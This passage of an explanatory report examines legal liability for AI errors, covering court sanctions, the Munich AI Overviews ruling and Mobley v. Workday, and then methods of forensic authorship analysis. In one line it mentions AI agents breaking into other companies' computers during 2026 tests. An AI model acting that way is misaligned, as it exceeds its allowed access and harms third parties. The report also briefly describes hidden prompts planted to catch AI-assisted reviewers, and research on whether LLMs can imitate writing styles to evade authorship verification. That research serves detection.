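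These contracts show how the companies would like to distribute losses, but not that the distribution is fair. The companies wrote the terms, and the student never agreed to them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of generative AI services, found that all the terms it examined made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules, but none explained how users could control what the model produced. The duty to check can also depend on the type of customer. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review and test output before use, but its enterprise terms contain no such duty, even though enterprise customers may have more people to do the checking.

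Treude thinks the arrangement made sense when a programmer closely supervised a tool that suggested code. It makes less sense when an AI agent plans and carries out a long series of changes, because the contracts treat everything the agent does as the user's own act. He suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving the plan, carrying out the change and releasing it. The programmer who asked for the enrolment feature and the manager who released it untested could then answer for different decisions.

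### A named owner for each judgement

Common responses to mixed work include requiring people to disclose their use of AI and keeping a provenance record, made during the work, of which person or system took each step. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that neither can show whether anyone understands and endorses the result. Two scientists reviewing a colleague's paper would tick the same box on a disclosure form even if one had used AI to polish criticisms she worked out herself and the other had submitted AI-generated criticisms he could not defend.

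Ye's example is ICML, a machine-learning conference that banned AI from some of its peer reviewing in 2026. The organisers used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to violate it. Ye argues that detecting AI use reveals little about which judgements a reviewer handed over. He proposes checkpoints at the decisions that matter most, such as the final recommendation on a paper. At each one, a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the decision, answer challenges and take responsibility for corrections.

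Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) go further in *Nobody Did This*. They doubt that the missing information always exists, because people who develop ideas in conversation with an AI system may never know which ideas were theirs. *Nobody Did This* cites a study by Zindulka and colleagues in which workers often failed to remember where content came from, especially when people did some steps and AI did others. Such a worker may have "procedural ownership" of the work, because they prompted, reviewed and accepted it, but be unable to defend its content.

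Their workshop proposal includes an exercise on this point. Participants receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with the AI agent, and must work out who had the main idea and who should answer if the central claim is wrong. The organisers, who also design the materials, predict that the log will not settle these questions. No log could settle who ought to answer, because that depends on people's duties as well as on what they did. For a simpler fault, such as GPT-4o's invented references in Hancock's declaration, a log would probably show exactly where the error came from.

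Both are position papers, and neither tests whether named owners make fewer mistakes. Ye's checkpoints do improve on an ordinary approval. Skimming the new code would not have been enough if the programmer had needed to explain how it handled enrolment. But a person can claim to own a judgement without having done the work behind it. On the defendants' account, Sawyer vouched under oath for an article that did not exist, and it took repeated questioning to get an admission that it was false. How well a checkpoint works therefore depends on the person asking the questions.

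Holding adopters more responsible may also encourage them to hide their use of AI. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists kept quiet about AI assistance because colleagues might see it as laziness. He wants workers to be able to disclose AI use without being automatically penalized.

### When the adopter could not have checked

Invented cases are unusually easy to catch, at least for a lawyer, but most of the people in Charlotin's database are representing themselves. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker's figures from April 2026, when 803 of 1,345 incidents involved self-represented litigants and 509 involved lawyers. Liu and colleagues note that self-represented litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. Rule 11 holds them to the same standard as lawyers, but its committee notes allow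 judges to take their situation into account.

Even professionals struggle with subtler errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. When he learned this, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. Software offers limited help with these errors. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. A system built on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, found 84.4 per cent of the mistakes. Its other scores imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so someone would still have to read the cases.

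Checking code or a medical decision may take more time or skill than the adopter has. Supporters of the approval rule can reply that nobody should sign what they cannot check. This reply is convincing in Aarons's case, because he could have summarised the transcript himself. It is less convincing for a hospital, because banning every tool whose reasoning doctors cannot verify might exclude some that diagnose better than doctors do. Ye also cites Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame despite having little control.

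The approval rule can deal with undetectable errors in two ways. If adopters are liable only for failing to make reasonable checks, as under Rule 11, a patient harmed by such an error recovers nothing from the hospital. If adopters are liable regardless, the patient recovers, but the hospital's last chance to check no longer justifies making it pay. The justification has to be that the hospital benefits from the tool and can insure against its errors, and a developer may benefit at least as much and be able to insure at least as well.

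### Junior signers and unsigned work

*Pavelic* was a dispute about whether the individual signer or the organisation should pay. A trial judge had ordered LeFlore's law firm to pay $100,000 and later shifted half of that to LeFlore. The Supreme Court ruled that only the individual signer could be sanctioned. Scalia argued that lawyers would take more care if they knew the whole penalty would fall on them. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that penalties for firms would encourage them to supervise their lawyers, and that judges should be free to sanction both.

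The rule-makers later largely sided with Marshall. Since 1993, Rule 11 has made a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Under the committee notes, a judge can also sanction an employer that tightly restricts what its lawyers may decide, either along with the signer or, in unusual circumstances, instead of the signer.

Making the university pay is sensible when a manager there expects a junior programmer to approve hundreds of changes a day. The programmer may have to risk the job to refuse, while the university can hire more reviewers or release less code. This keeps the main advantage of the approval rule, since a student harmed by a fault still doesn't have to prove who wrote it. Training alone should not excuse an employer. In Brinsa's case, the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the court spared it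 while ordering the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. But the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he was hardly a junior employee without influence. An employer whose policy tells overworked juniors to check everything would have a much weaker excuse.

If nobody signs a court paper, the judge must strike it unless someone promptly corrects the omission. No judge performs this check on software, so an unapproved change can go into service and cause harm before anyone notices that no person reviewed it. A law could require a named approver for important systems, but it would still need a rule for organisations that ignored it.

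One solution is to treat using or publishing the work as adoption, whether or not anyone signed it. Rule 11 already covers anyone who signs a paper, files it or later argues from it. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's advice although, as far as the ruling shows, no employee approved the message. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes invented material in one of the firm's publications. Under the same approach, KPMG would answer for that material, whichever employee or tool introduced it.

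When an AI agent writes and releases a change by itself, no human has a chance to check it before release. The university could still answer for the change, because it chose to let the agent release code without review. But it would be liable for how it set up the work, and a court would have to examine what the agent was allowed to do.

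## The view that the company behind the AI system should answer for it

A university can decide what an AI agent may release, but only the developer can retrain the model that wrote the faulty code. The developer also tests the model before release and may receive reports of faults from thousands of customers, while the university in the enrolment case sees a single crash. If the model tends to leave out checks for division by zero, the developer can correct this once for all customers, who would otherwise each have to catch the fault themselves.

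The developer can also spread the cost of harm across its customers. A student may be unable to cover a $10,000 loss, but a developer with a million subscribers could cover $2 million of claims a year by charging each subscriber $2 more a year. The price of the model would then reflect the harm it does, and customers would have a reason to prefer a safer one.

Companies already answer for the mistakes of the writers and doctors they employ. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that if they did not also answer for the mistakes of an AI system, they would have an incentive to replace people with AI regardless of the quality of the work. But Schneier would hold whoever deploys the system responsible, so his argument applies to a developer only when the developer also runs the service. In Air Canada's case, it would apply to the airline.

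### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic case for developer liability draws on the work of Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar. He proposed putting the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider.

Suppose 2,000 universities use the same coding model, and each loses an average of $100 a year to division-by-zero faults, or $200,000 in total. The developer could prevent these faults by improving its training and testing, for $50,000 a year. The universities could also prevent them by reviewing changes more closely, for $60 each, or $120,000 in total. Both options cost less than the harm, but the developer's is much cheaper. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will spend $50,000 to avoid $200,000 in claims.

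The same reasoning can support holding the user responsible. In the example of the mismatched currency units, a programmer at the university can quickly find out whether its payment system expects dollars or cents, while the developer would have to study 2,000 payment systems. Suppose prevention would cost the universities $20,000 in total and the developer $400,000, and the harm is again $200,000. A developer liable for everything will pay the claims, because that is cheaper than preventing the faults. The universities could prevent the faults for a tenth of the cost of the harm, but they have little reason to, since the developer pays the claims.

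Invented legal citations are harder to classify. The lawyer seems to be the least-cost avoider, since checking a citation is quick. But an easy precaution does little good if people predictably skip it, and the developer may then be the better party to hold responsible.

A court will rarely have figures as neat as these. The argument may be more useful to legislators, who can decide in advance which party should be liable for a whole class of faults. It also doesn't require them to choose one party. When the developer's testing and the user's review would each catch faults that the other misses, making both pay a share of the loss gives both a reason to take care.

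### Google's AI summaries in a German court

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results. The case, LG München I (2026), concerned a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January, the overviews for that search began with "Yes" and accused the business of dishonest practices, such as luring customers into paid subscriptions without their knowledge. They also falsely linked the publishers to other companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers.

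The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used, and directed them to an online form. They submitted the form, and about three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had meanwhile produced a similar text.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, so it could be liable only if it failed to act after someone had told it about an obvious violation. Germany's highest civil court had applied this rule to ordinary search results, because a search engine cannot check the whole web and usually has no contact with the people who write the pages.

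The Munich judges held that the rule did not fit AI Overviews. The system had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words, under its own headings, with advice on what customers should do. Some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and Google could have compared the summary with its source pages without contacting their authors. The judges also thought that people could find their way around the web with ordinary search results, so AI summaries did not need the special protection search engines have.

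Google's lawyers added that users could follow the links to check a summary, and knew they should not trust AI output blindly. The judges were willing to assume this, but the chance to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. A newspaper can be liable for a misleading headline even though readers could turn to the article inside. The judges also pointed out that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

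Another part of the reasoning is close to the general case for developer liability. The publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked websites, because those owners never made the false claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious falsehood could have had nobody to sue.

The ruling does not establish that developers must pay for every AI error. The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault, but they won only an interim injunction, not damages. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the injunction. The judges refused to ban two of the statements, one because the publishers had not shown it to be false and the other because it did not appear in the overviews. They also left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained.

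Google said it would appeal and described the decision as "not yet final", according to Security Management, a trade magazine. Four days after that decision, a Berlin court took a different approach and rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search results, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The Berlin judges thought users understood the summaries as drawn from other websites, and saw Google as providing only the technical framework. Grünecker finds this closer to the traditional treatment of search engines, which have always selected and arranged information automatically. The two rulings concern different kinds of claim, so both could stand, but they differ on whose statement an AI summary is.

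Google built the system and published the output on its own website, so someone who thinks publishers should answer for what they publish would reach the same result as the Munich court. The case therefore cannot show who should pay when one company builds a system and another uses it.

### Hiring software as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in federal court in California, involves two separate companies of this kind. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform to screen applicants. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that he was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

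Title VII, a federal law against employment discrimination, covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. The federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar provisions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent, since they appeared to have given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

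In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. As she read the complaint, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be the employer's agent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that the software disproportionately excluded protected groups, which do not depend on intent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the decision partly to a desire to avoid loopholes in liability. Without the agency theory, a vendor could screen out applicants for thousands of employers and argue that it was not liable because it was not the employer.

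One difficulty is that an agent normally acts under someone else's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, which an employer can have even if it rarely uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, turn features off, audit the results or override a rejection.

Chang would settle such cases by asking who really makes the decision. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people automatically, but not if it supplies a database without scoring anyone. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor is an agent when recruiters almost always follow them. A claimant would then need evidence of how recruiters behave, such as how often they override the software, and the court would not have to decide who wrote any particular assessment.

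The test would suit a programmer who approves every change an AI model proposes. But the student in the enrolment case would need a legal basis other than *Mobley* for suing the developer, because the words "any agent" come from laws on employment discrimination.

The case is also far from a verdict. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants across the country to join a collective claim for age discrimination. The group could be very large, since Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the bar at this stage is low and that defendants typically ask the court to break up the group once the parties have exchanged evidence. In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July she refused to allow a mid-case appeal over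 the age claims while the parties were still exchanging evidence, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). These rulings do not decide whether the software discriminated or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent.

### Lawsuits or new rules in Washington

The Trump administration says it wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws work better than new regulation.

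However, existing law does not clearly make the creators liable. A developer that took reasonable care is not negligent, and courts may disagree about whether to treat software as a product. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be liable under existing law. A careless operator can still be negligent, but the problem is serious when everyone involved took reasonable care.

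A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That power might prevent some accidents but would not by itself compensate anyone.

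The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. In early December it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The student in the enrolment case is a third party because they neither chose the model nor accepted the developer's terms. The liability rule would therefore help someone not covered by the contracts between developers and users. The rule would fit best if an AI agent broke into another company's computers, as agents did during several tests in 2026. It is less clear whether a faulty line of code that a programmer approved would count as the model's action or the programmer's.

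### Misuse, modified models and private instructions

Developer liability is difficult to defend when a user sets out to do harm. If a programmer asks a model for code that secretly deletes students' records, the programmer could easily have avoided the harm by not asking. Supporters can reply that developers know some people will make such requests and can train their models to refuse. This supports a rule like the one in Hawley and Murphy's bill, under which the developer pays if its safeguards were unreasonably weak, but not a rule that makes the developer pay for every crime committed with its model.

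Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, change it and run it privately. The developer can no longer correct every copy and may never learn what people use the model for. Under Chang's theory, a company that only publishes weights is not an employer's agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it. The employer that runs the model is responsible for the results.

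The developer did choose to give up that control, and it still knows more than most users about how it trained the model. One compromise would make the developer answer for faults present at release, and anyone who modified the model answer for faults they added. An expert could help a court apply this rule by giving the original and modified versions the same task many times. If both regularly made the same mistake, the modification would probably not be the cause.

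Even with an unmodified model, the fault may come from instructions the developer never saw. The university might have told the coding model to leave out safety checks so the enrolment program would run faster. Chang discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information. The journalist had chosen the prompt, and he recognised the falsehood within about 90 minutes. In Chang's view, the journalist was still making the decisions. The Munich case was different because Google's autocomplete had suggested the damaging search term.

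A developer could reasonably use the university's instruction to reduce its share of the loss. But it should have to produce the instruction, because a company that runs the model on its own computers may have a record of it, while the student doesn't. The developer would also have a weaker excuse if the model had followed an obviously dangerous instruction without giving any warning.

### The effect on useful products

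Developers may withdraw useful products if claims cost too much. Google's lawyers told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the judges replied that Google had neither explained nor substantiated this. The volume of errors makes the worry understandable. Schneier cites tests in which AI Overviews were wrong about 10 per cent of the time and estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. The true number is probably lower, because he assumes that every search produces an overview. He also says most errors are benign. He thinks it would be good if liability forced Google to make harmful errors very rare, although he accepts that some current uses of AI agents might stop being commercially viable.

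A developer that has to pay for the harm its product causes is more likely to keep offering the product if it can charge for the benefits. Suppose a coding model earns its developer $1 million a year, saves its users another $10 million and causes $2 million of harm. The model does far more good than harm, but a developer that pays for all the harm will lose $1 million a year unless it raises its prices. Its users can easily afford the increase, so the model will probably stay on sale. A developer that gives away an open-weight model can't recover the money through higher prices, so it might decide not to release the model.

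Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as employers' agents for decades without their industries collapsing. Companies can also redistribute the cost by contract, and Workday already negotiates with its customers over who will cover which legal claims. This is a fair answer for a large software vendor but less reassuring for a small developer, because a staffing agency's mistake usually affects only its own clients, while a fault in a widely used model can produce thousands of claims at once.

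Victims would still have to show that the developer's system produced the fault. This was easy in Munich, where Google's system had clearly written the overview. Mobley also has helpful evidence, because a recruiter is unlikely to have read and rejected an application within minutes. In the enrolment case, the developer could argue that the programmer typed the division by zero, or that a colleague added it later. If no record of the program's history survives, the student may have only the code as evidence.

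## Whether writing style can identify a human author

When no record shows who wrote a text, an investigator can look for evidence in the text itself. The investigator usually compares a questioned document, whose author is in dispute, with known documents, whose authors are undisputed. This comparison might help a university find out which of two employees wrote a false notice to students, or whether a manager wrote an email that carries her name.

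Mikros (2025) writes in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that identifying an author by comparing writing styles assumes that people differ in their language habits and that each person's habits are stable enough to compare. Both assumptions are harder to defend now that people write with AI.

### Why habits differ, and when they change

Linguists call a person's own version of a language an idiolect. Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, traces idiolects to how people store language. As Mikros summarises the theory, people remember chunks, from parts of words to whole phrases and sentence patterns, and produce them automatically instead of building sentences one word at a time from grammatical rules. The more often someone uses a chunk, the more readily it comes to mind. No two people have heard, read and written the same things, so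 they store different chunks.

The chunks that distinguish an author can look ordinary. *Examining an author's individual grammar* lists some that seem peculiar to Dickens, such as "I could not" do something "without seeing it". On Nini's theory, an idiolect also changes over a lifetime because people keep picking up new language, so letters from someone's student days may be a poor guide to the emails they write thirty years later.

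An analyst can sometimes identify an author without assuming that everyone uses language in a unique way. Grant points out in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* that choosing between two colleagues requires only writing habits that distinguish them. The analyst would need evidence about a whole population to show that nobody else could have written the text.

A more serious difficulty is that people write differently for different readers. Grant describes a study of Twitter in which Bamman and colleagues found word choices that distinguished men from women. Women whose followers were mostly men tended to make the choices typical of men, and vice versa. An apparent trait of the writer may therefore be partly a response to the audience.

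Genre causes a similar problem. Nini cites research showing that function words such as "the", "of" and "but" vary more with genre than with author. An analyst who compares a manager's text messages with a formal report could mistake a change of genre for a change of author. Comparing documents of the same genre avoids this mistake, but a document in that genre whose author is known may not exist.

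### Forensic stylistics and the Unabomber

In forensic stylistics, a trained reader collects documents a suspect is known to have written and notes what the suspect prefers wherever the language offers a choice, for example in spelling, punctuation or stock phrases. The reader then looks for the same preferences in the questioned document, checks how common they are among other writers, and judges whether the combination suggests that the suspect wrote it.

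The most famous comparison of this kind helped to catch the Unabomber, who killed and maimed people with bombs in the United States. In 1995 two newspapers published his anonymous manifesto under threat of further violence. Relatives of Theodore Kaczynski recognised the ideas and the style, and gave the FBI letters and other documents he had written. Jim Fitzgerald, an FBI agent, made more than 600 comparisons between these and the manifesto, according to Grant. Some involved sentences that matched almost word for word, while others were only "somewhat similar". The FBI used his analysis to get a warrant for Kaczynski's cabin, where agents found bomb-making materials. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998.

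The search proved Fitzgerald right, but one success is weak evidence of how often such comparisons are wrong. Fitzgerald, who claimed no expertise in linguistics at the time, only presented the similarities. Nobody can judge the significance of hundreds of similarities without knowing how many another writer's letters would have produced. He also included shared themes, which may arise because two people read the same books. Robin Lakoff, a linguist acting for the defence, argued that the comparison did not even establish probable cause for a search, a much lower standard than proof of guilt, but the court disagreed.

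Mikros describes a narrower comparison that connected the manifesto to Kaczynski's other writings through twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably". Each is ordinary, so the argument depends on finding them together. Suppose each appears in a third of long essays. If they were independent, only one essay in 531,441 (3^12) would contain all twelve. But a writer who likes "clearly" in formal arguments probably likes "presumably" too, so such essays would be much more common than that. An analyst would have to search comparable essays to find the actual rate.

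Unusual features can mislead as well. Chaski (2013), in *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification*, criticises a later report by Fitzgerald that treated the spelling "don;t" as a unique marker of one writer. The spelling appeared only in typed documents, and the handwritten ones had a normal apostrophe. Chaski attributes it to a typist not pressing the shift key, a common beginner's mistake. She promotes a rival computational method, but her objection is good whichever method is better.

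An analyst who starts with the questioned document could pick out whatever features happen to match the suspect. Grant has proposed a five-part procedure to guard against this. The analyst learns as little as possible about the case, describes the known documents, and chooses features that are consistent for each candidate and differ between candidates. Only then does the analyst look for those features in the questioned document and draw a conclusion.

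### Burrows's Delta

Stylometry measures writing style statistically, often using words so common that readers hardly notice them. In 1963 Mosteller and Wallace used function words to study the disputed authorship of the *Federalist Papers*, a set of American political essays. Function words are useful because every text contains plenty of them, whatever its topic. Burrows's Delta, a method from 2002, uses the most frequent words to calculate a distance between two texts.

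The analyst counts each frequent word and divides by the length of the text. Each rate then becomes a z-score, which measures how far it is from the average in a wider collection of texts:

z = (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rate usually varies from text to text. Delta is the average absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores, where N is the number of words in the comparison:

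Delta(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |z_N(A) − z_N(B)|) / N

Suppose either Ana or Ben wrote a 1,000-word notice to students. It contains "the" 60 times, "of" 25 times and "but" 7 times. The table gives the rates per hundred words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Notice | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 (+1) | 6.5 (+1.5) | 4.5 (−0.5) |
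| of | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 (−1) | 2.5 (−1) | 3.5 (+1) |
| but | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 (+1) | 0.6 (+0.5) | 0.7 (+1) |

The distance between the notice and Ana's known documents is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.33. For Ben it is (1.5 + 2 + 0) / 3, or 1.17. Ana is the closer match, although Ben uses "but" at the same rate as the notice. Without z-scores, differences in a very common word such as "the" would outweigh differences in rarer ones.

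Real analyses use hundreds or thousands of words. Nini describes experiments in which Evert and colleagues reduced every z-score to +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the writer used the word more often than average, about as often, or less often. This made several versions of Delta almost as accurate as the best one. Authors therefore seem to differ mainly in which words they overuse and underuse, and less in how much they do so. In the example, Ana is on the same side of the average as the notice for all three words, while Ben is on the same side for only one.

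Delta always produces a nearest candidate, even if none of the candidates wrote the text. If a third colleague had written the notice, the calculation would still place it closer to Ana's writing than to Ben's. An analyst could reject any match beyond a certain distance, but Grant notes that there is no principled way to choose the cutoff.

### The likelihood ratio

A ranking also does not tell a court how strong the evidence is. The likelihood ratio does, by comparing how probable the evidence is under two rival hypotheses:

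likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if Ana wrote the notice / probability of the evidence if someone else did

Suppose the notice contains a combination of habits that appears in 60 per cent of notices by Ana and 3 per cent of notices by other staff. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.03, or 20. If other staff also used the combination in 60 per cent of their notices, the ratio would be 1, and the match would not be evidence that Ana wrote the notice, however closely it resembled her writing.

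A likelihood ratio of 20 does not mean that Ana is 20 times more likely than not to have written the notice. That also depends on the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone considers the style evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If everyone with access to the account is equally likely to have written the notice, the size of the group determines the prior odds.

| People with access | Prior odds that Ana wrote it | Posterior odds | Probability that Ana wrote it |
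|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| 21 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 500 | 1 to 499 | 20 to 499 | 4% |

A style match that is nearly conclusive when only two people had access is almost useless when 500 did. Under the civil standard of proof, a claim that relied only on that match would fail if 21 or more people had access. The claim could still succeed with other evidence, such as a door log showing that only three of them were in the building.

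The comparison group also matters because colleagues may share writing habits. If the university gives staff a template for notices, the habits might appear in 30 per cent of notices by Ana's colleagues, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 2. An analyst who measured how rare the habits are among the general public would miss this.

Grant thinks experts should explain how much weight the style evidence deserves and leave the final decision to the court. He also argues that the police or other investigators should justify any closed list of candidates. In 2022, he knew of no reported casework on disputed texts that used numerical likelihood ratios, although some analysts applied the same logic in words. Numbers might not make the evidence easy to understand. Grant cites experiments by Martire and colleagues in which mock jurors tended to treat weak evidence of guilt as evidence of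 innocence.

### Tested accuracy

*Stylometry and forensic science* (Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2007 study in which Grieve compared 39 measures of style. Short sequences of two or three characters were the most accurate for identifying authors, and accuracy fell as he added authors.

Disputed texts are also often short. The criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words, according to Grant, and standard methods work poorly below about 500 words. Cammarota and colleagues add that researchers often test methods on long texts of similar genre and topic, which makes them look more accurate than they would be in a real case.

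Chaski wants analysts to find these limits before they take cases, by testing each method on writing of verified authorship that is as short, messy and varied as real evidence. The tests should establish how many words the method needs to reach a chosen accuracy, such as 90 per cent. In her view, most literary methods fail this test because they need far longer texts. She also says that long experience "simply means that a person has been hired a lot", and she does not accept it as a substitute for testing.

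Newer methods do fairly well on short texts when there are few candidates. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested LUAR, a neural network that represents writing style as a set of numbers. It picked the right author from 50 bloggers 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. The texts across their study averaged 190 words, but LUAR had about 60 known posts from each blogger, and the true author was always among the candidates. A simpler system correctly identified who wrote 94 per cent of emails by 20 Enron employees. That fell to 85 per cent once Malik and Awan removed signatures and quoted text, so part of the original accuracy did not come from style.

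Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used the authorship model LUAR to compare pairs of Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. Given one same-author pair and one different-author pair, LUAR placed the same-author reviews closer together about 96 per cent of the time. The distances for the two kinds of pair overlapped, so any cutoff would produce some errors. If a cutoff matched 90 per cent of same-author pairs and 10 per cent of different-author pairs, a match would have a likelihood ratio of 9. If the suspect were one of ten equally likely authors, a match would then give only a 50 per cent chance that the suspect wrote the text.

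Identifying an author from a very large pool of candidates is harder still. Grant reports that Kredens and colleagues searched a forum with 114,000 authors, starting from a single post. Another post by the same person appeared in the top thirty results 47.9 per cent of the time. With 588,000 authors, the figure fell to 19.2 per cent. Such a search could give the police a useful list of leads, but it would not be nearly enough to prove who wrote the post.

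### Testing the procedure used in the case

Grant argues that analysts should validate not just methods but protocols, meaning complete procedures for particular kinds of case. A published error rate shows how often a method fails across a set of test problems, but an actual case may involve a different genre, shorter texts or more similar writers. Grant cites an automatic voice comparison that performed markedly worse when Morrison tested it under conditions like those of the actual case.

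A protocol might be written for emails of 50 to 250 words with a handful of candidate authors, and it would cover every decision from choosing the features to wording the conclusion. To estimate its error rate, several analysts would apply it to texts whose authors the organisers already knew. In a real case, the analyst could also set aside some of Ana's and Ben's known emails and check whether the procedure attributed them correctly. If it failed, its result for the disputed notice would be worth very little, however well it had done elsewhere.

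A protocol should cover more than the statistics, as Grant's experience shows. In 2004 London police told him they would have to release a terrorism suspect in forty hours unless they could prove the suspect had written a particular document. Grant now believes he had compromised the analysis before it began. He has since worked on about twenty cases in which a case manager deals with the client and a separate analyst sees as little of the background as possible. The analyst can't avoid all of it, because disputed texts often describe the events in question.

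This standard is sensible for a murder trial but expensive for a student who has lost $10,000. It also requires enough writing of known authorship to set some aside for testing.

### Imitation by people and by AI

People imitated each other's writing long before language models existed. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then impersonated her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons but used them for a different grammatical purpose, which helped forensic linguists expose him.

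Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o could imitate a real person's writing style by giving it samples of their emails, text messages or tweets and asking it to rewrite someone else's text in the same style. Their prompts ranged from a single sentence to a process in which the model compared several plans and drafts. Six authorship verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, although one often gave inconclusive scores. The elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected human writing by a different person. One likely reason is that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary, whereas people keep repeating their favourite words and phrases.

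Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six newer models could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. Each model read three of a reviewer's texts and wrote a review of a different kind of product. LUAR accepted 32.5 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews as the reviewer's own, compared with 2.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and none for the other three models. Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences taken exactly from the samples, compared with 58 in the human baseline, which compared each reviewer's own texts with one another. An analyst with the same samples could easily spot the copying, but a forger might have used private emails that the analyst never sees.

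These results apply to people who make little effort. Gupta and Ishihara also cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open-source models succeeded against verification systems up to 78 per cent of the time. Newer models may also imitate better. Mikros cites a 2025 study of Japanese texts in which a more recent OpenAI model wrote more like a human than GPT-4o did.

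An analyst can correctly recognize a text as an imitation without learning who forged it. If the analysis shows that Ana did not write an email in her name, the forger could be anyone who had a chatbot and some of her old messages.

### When AI has edited the documents

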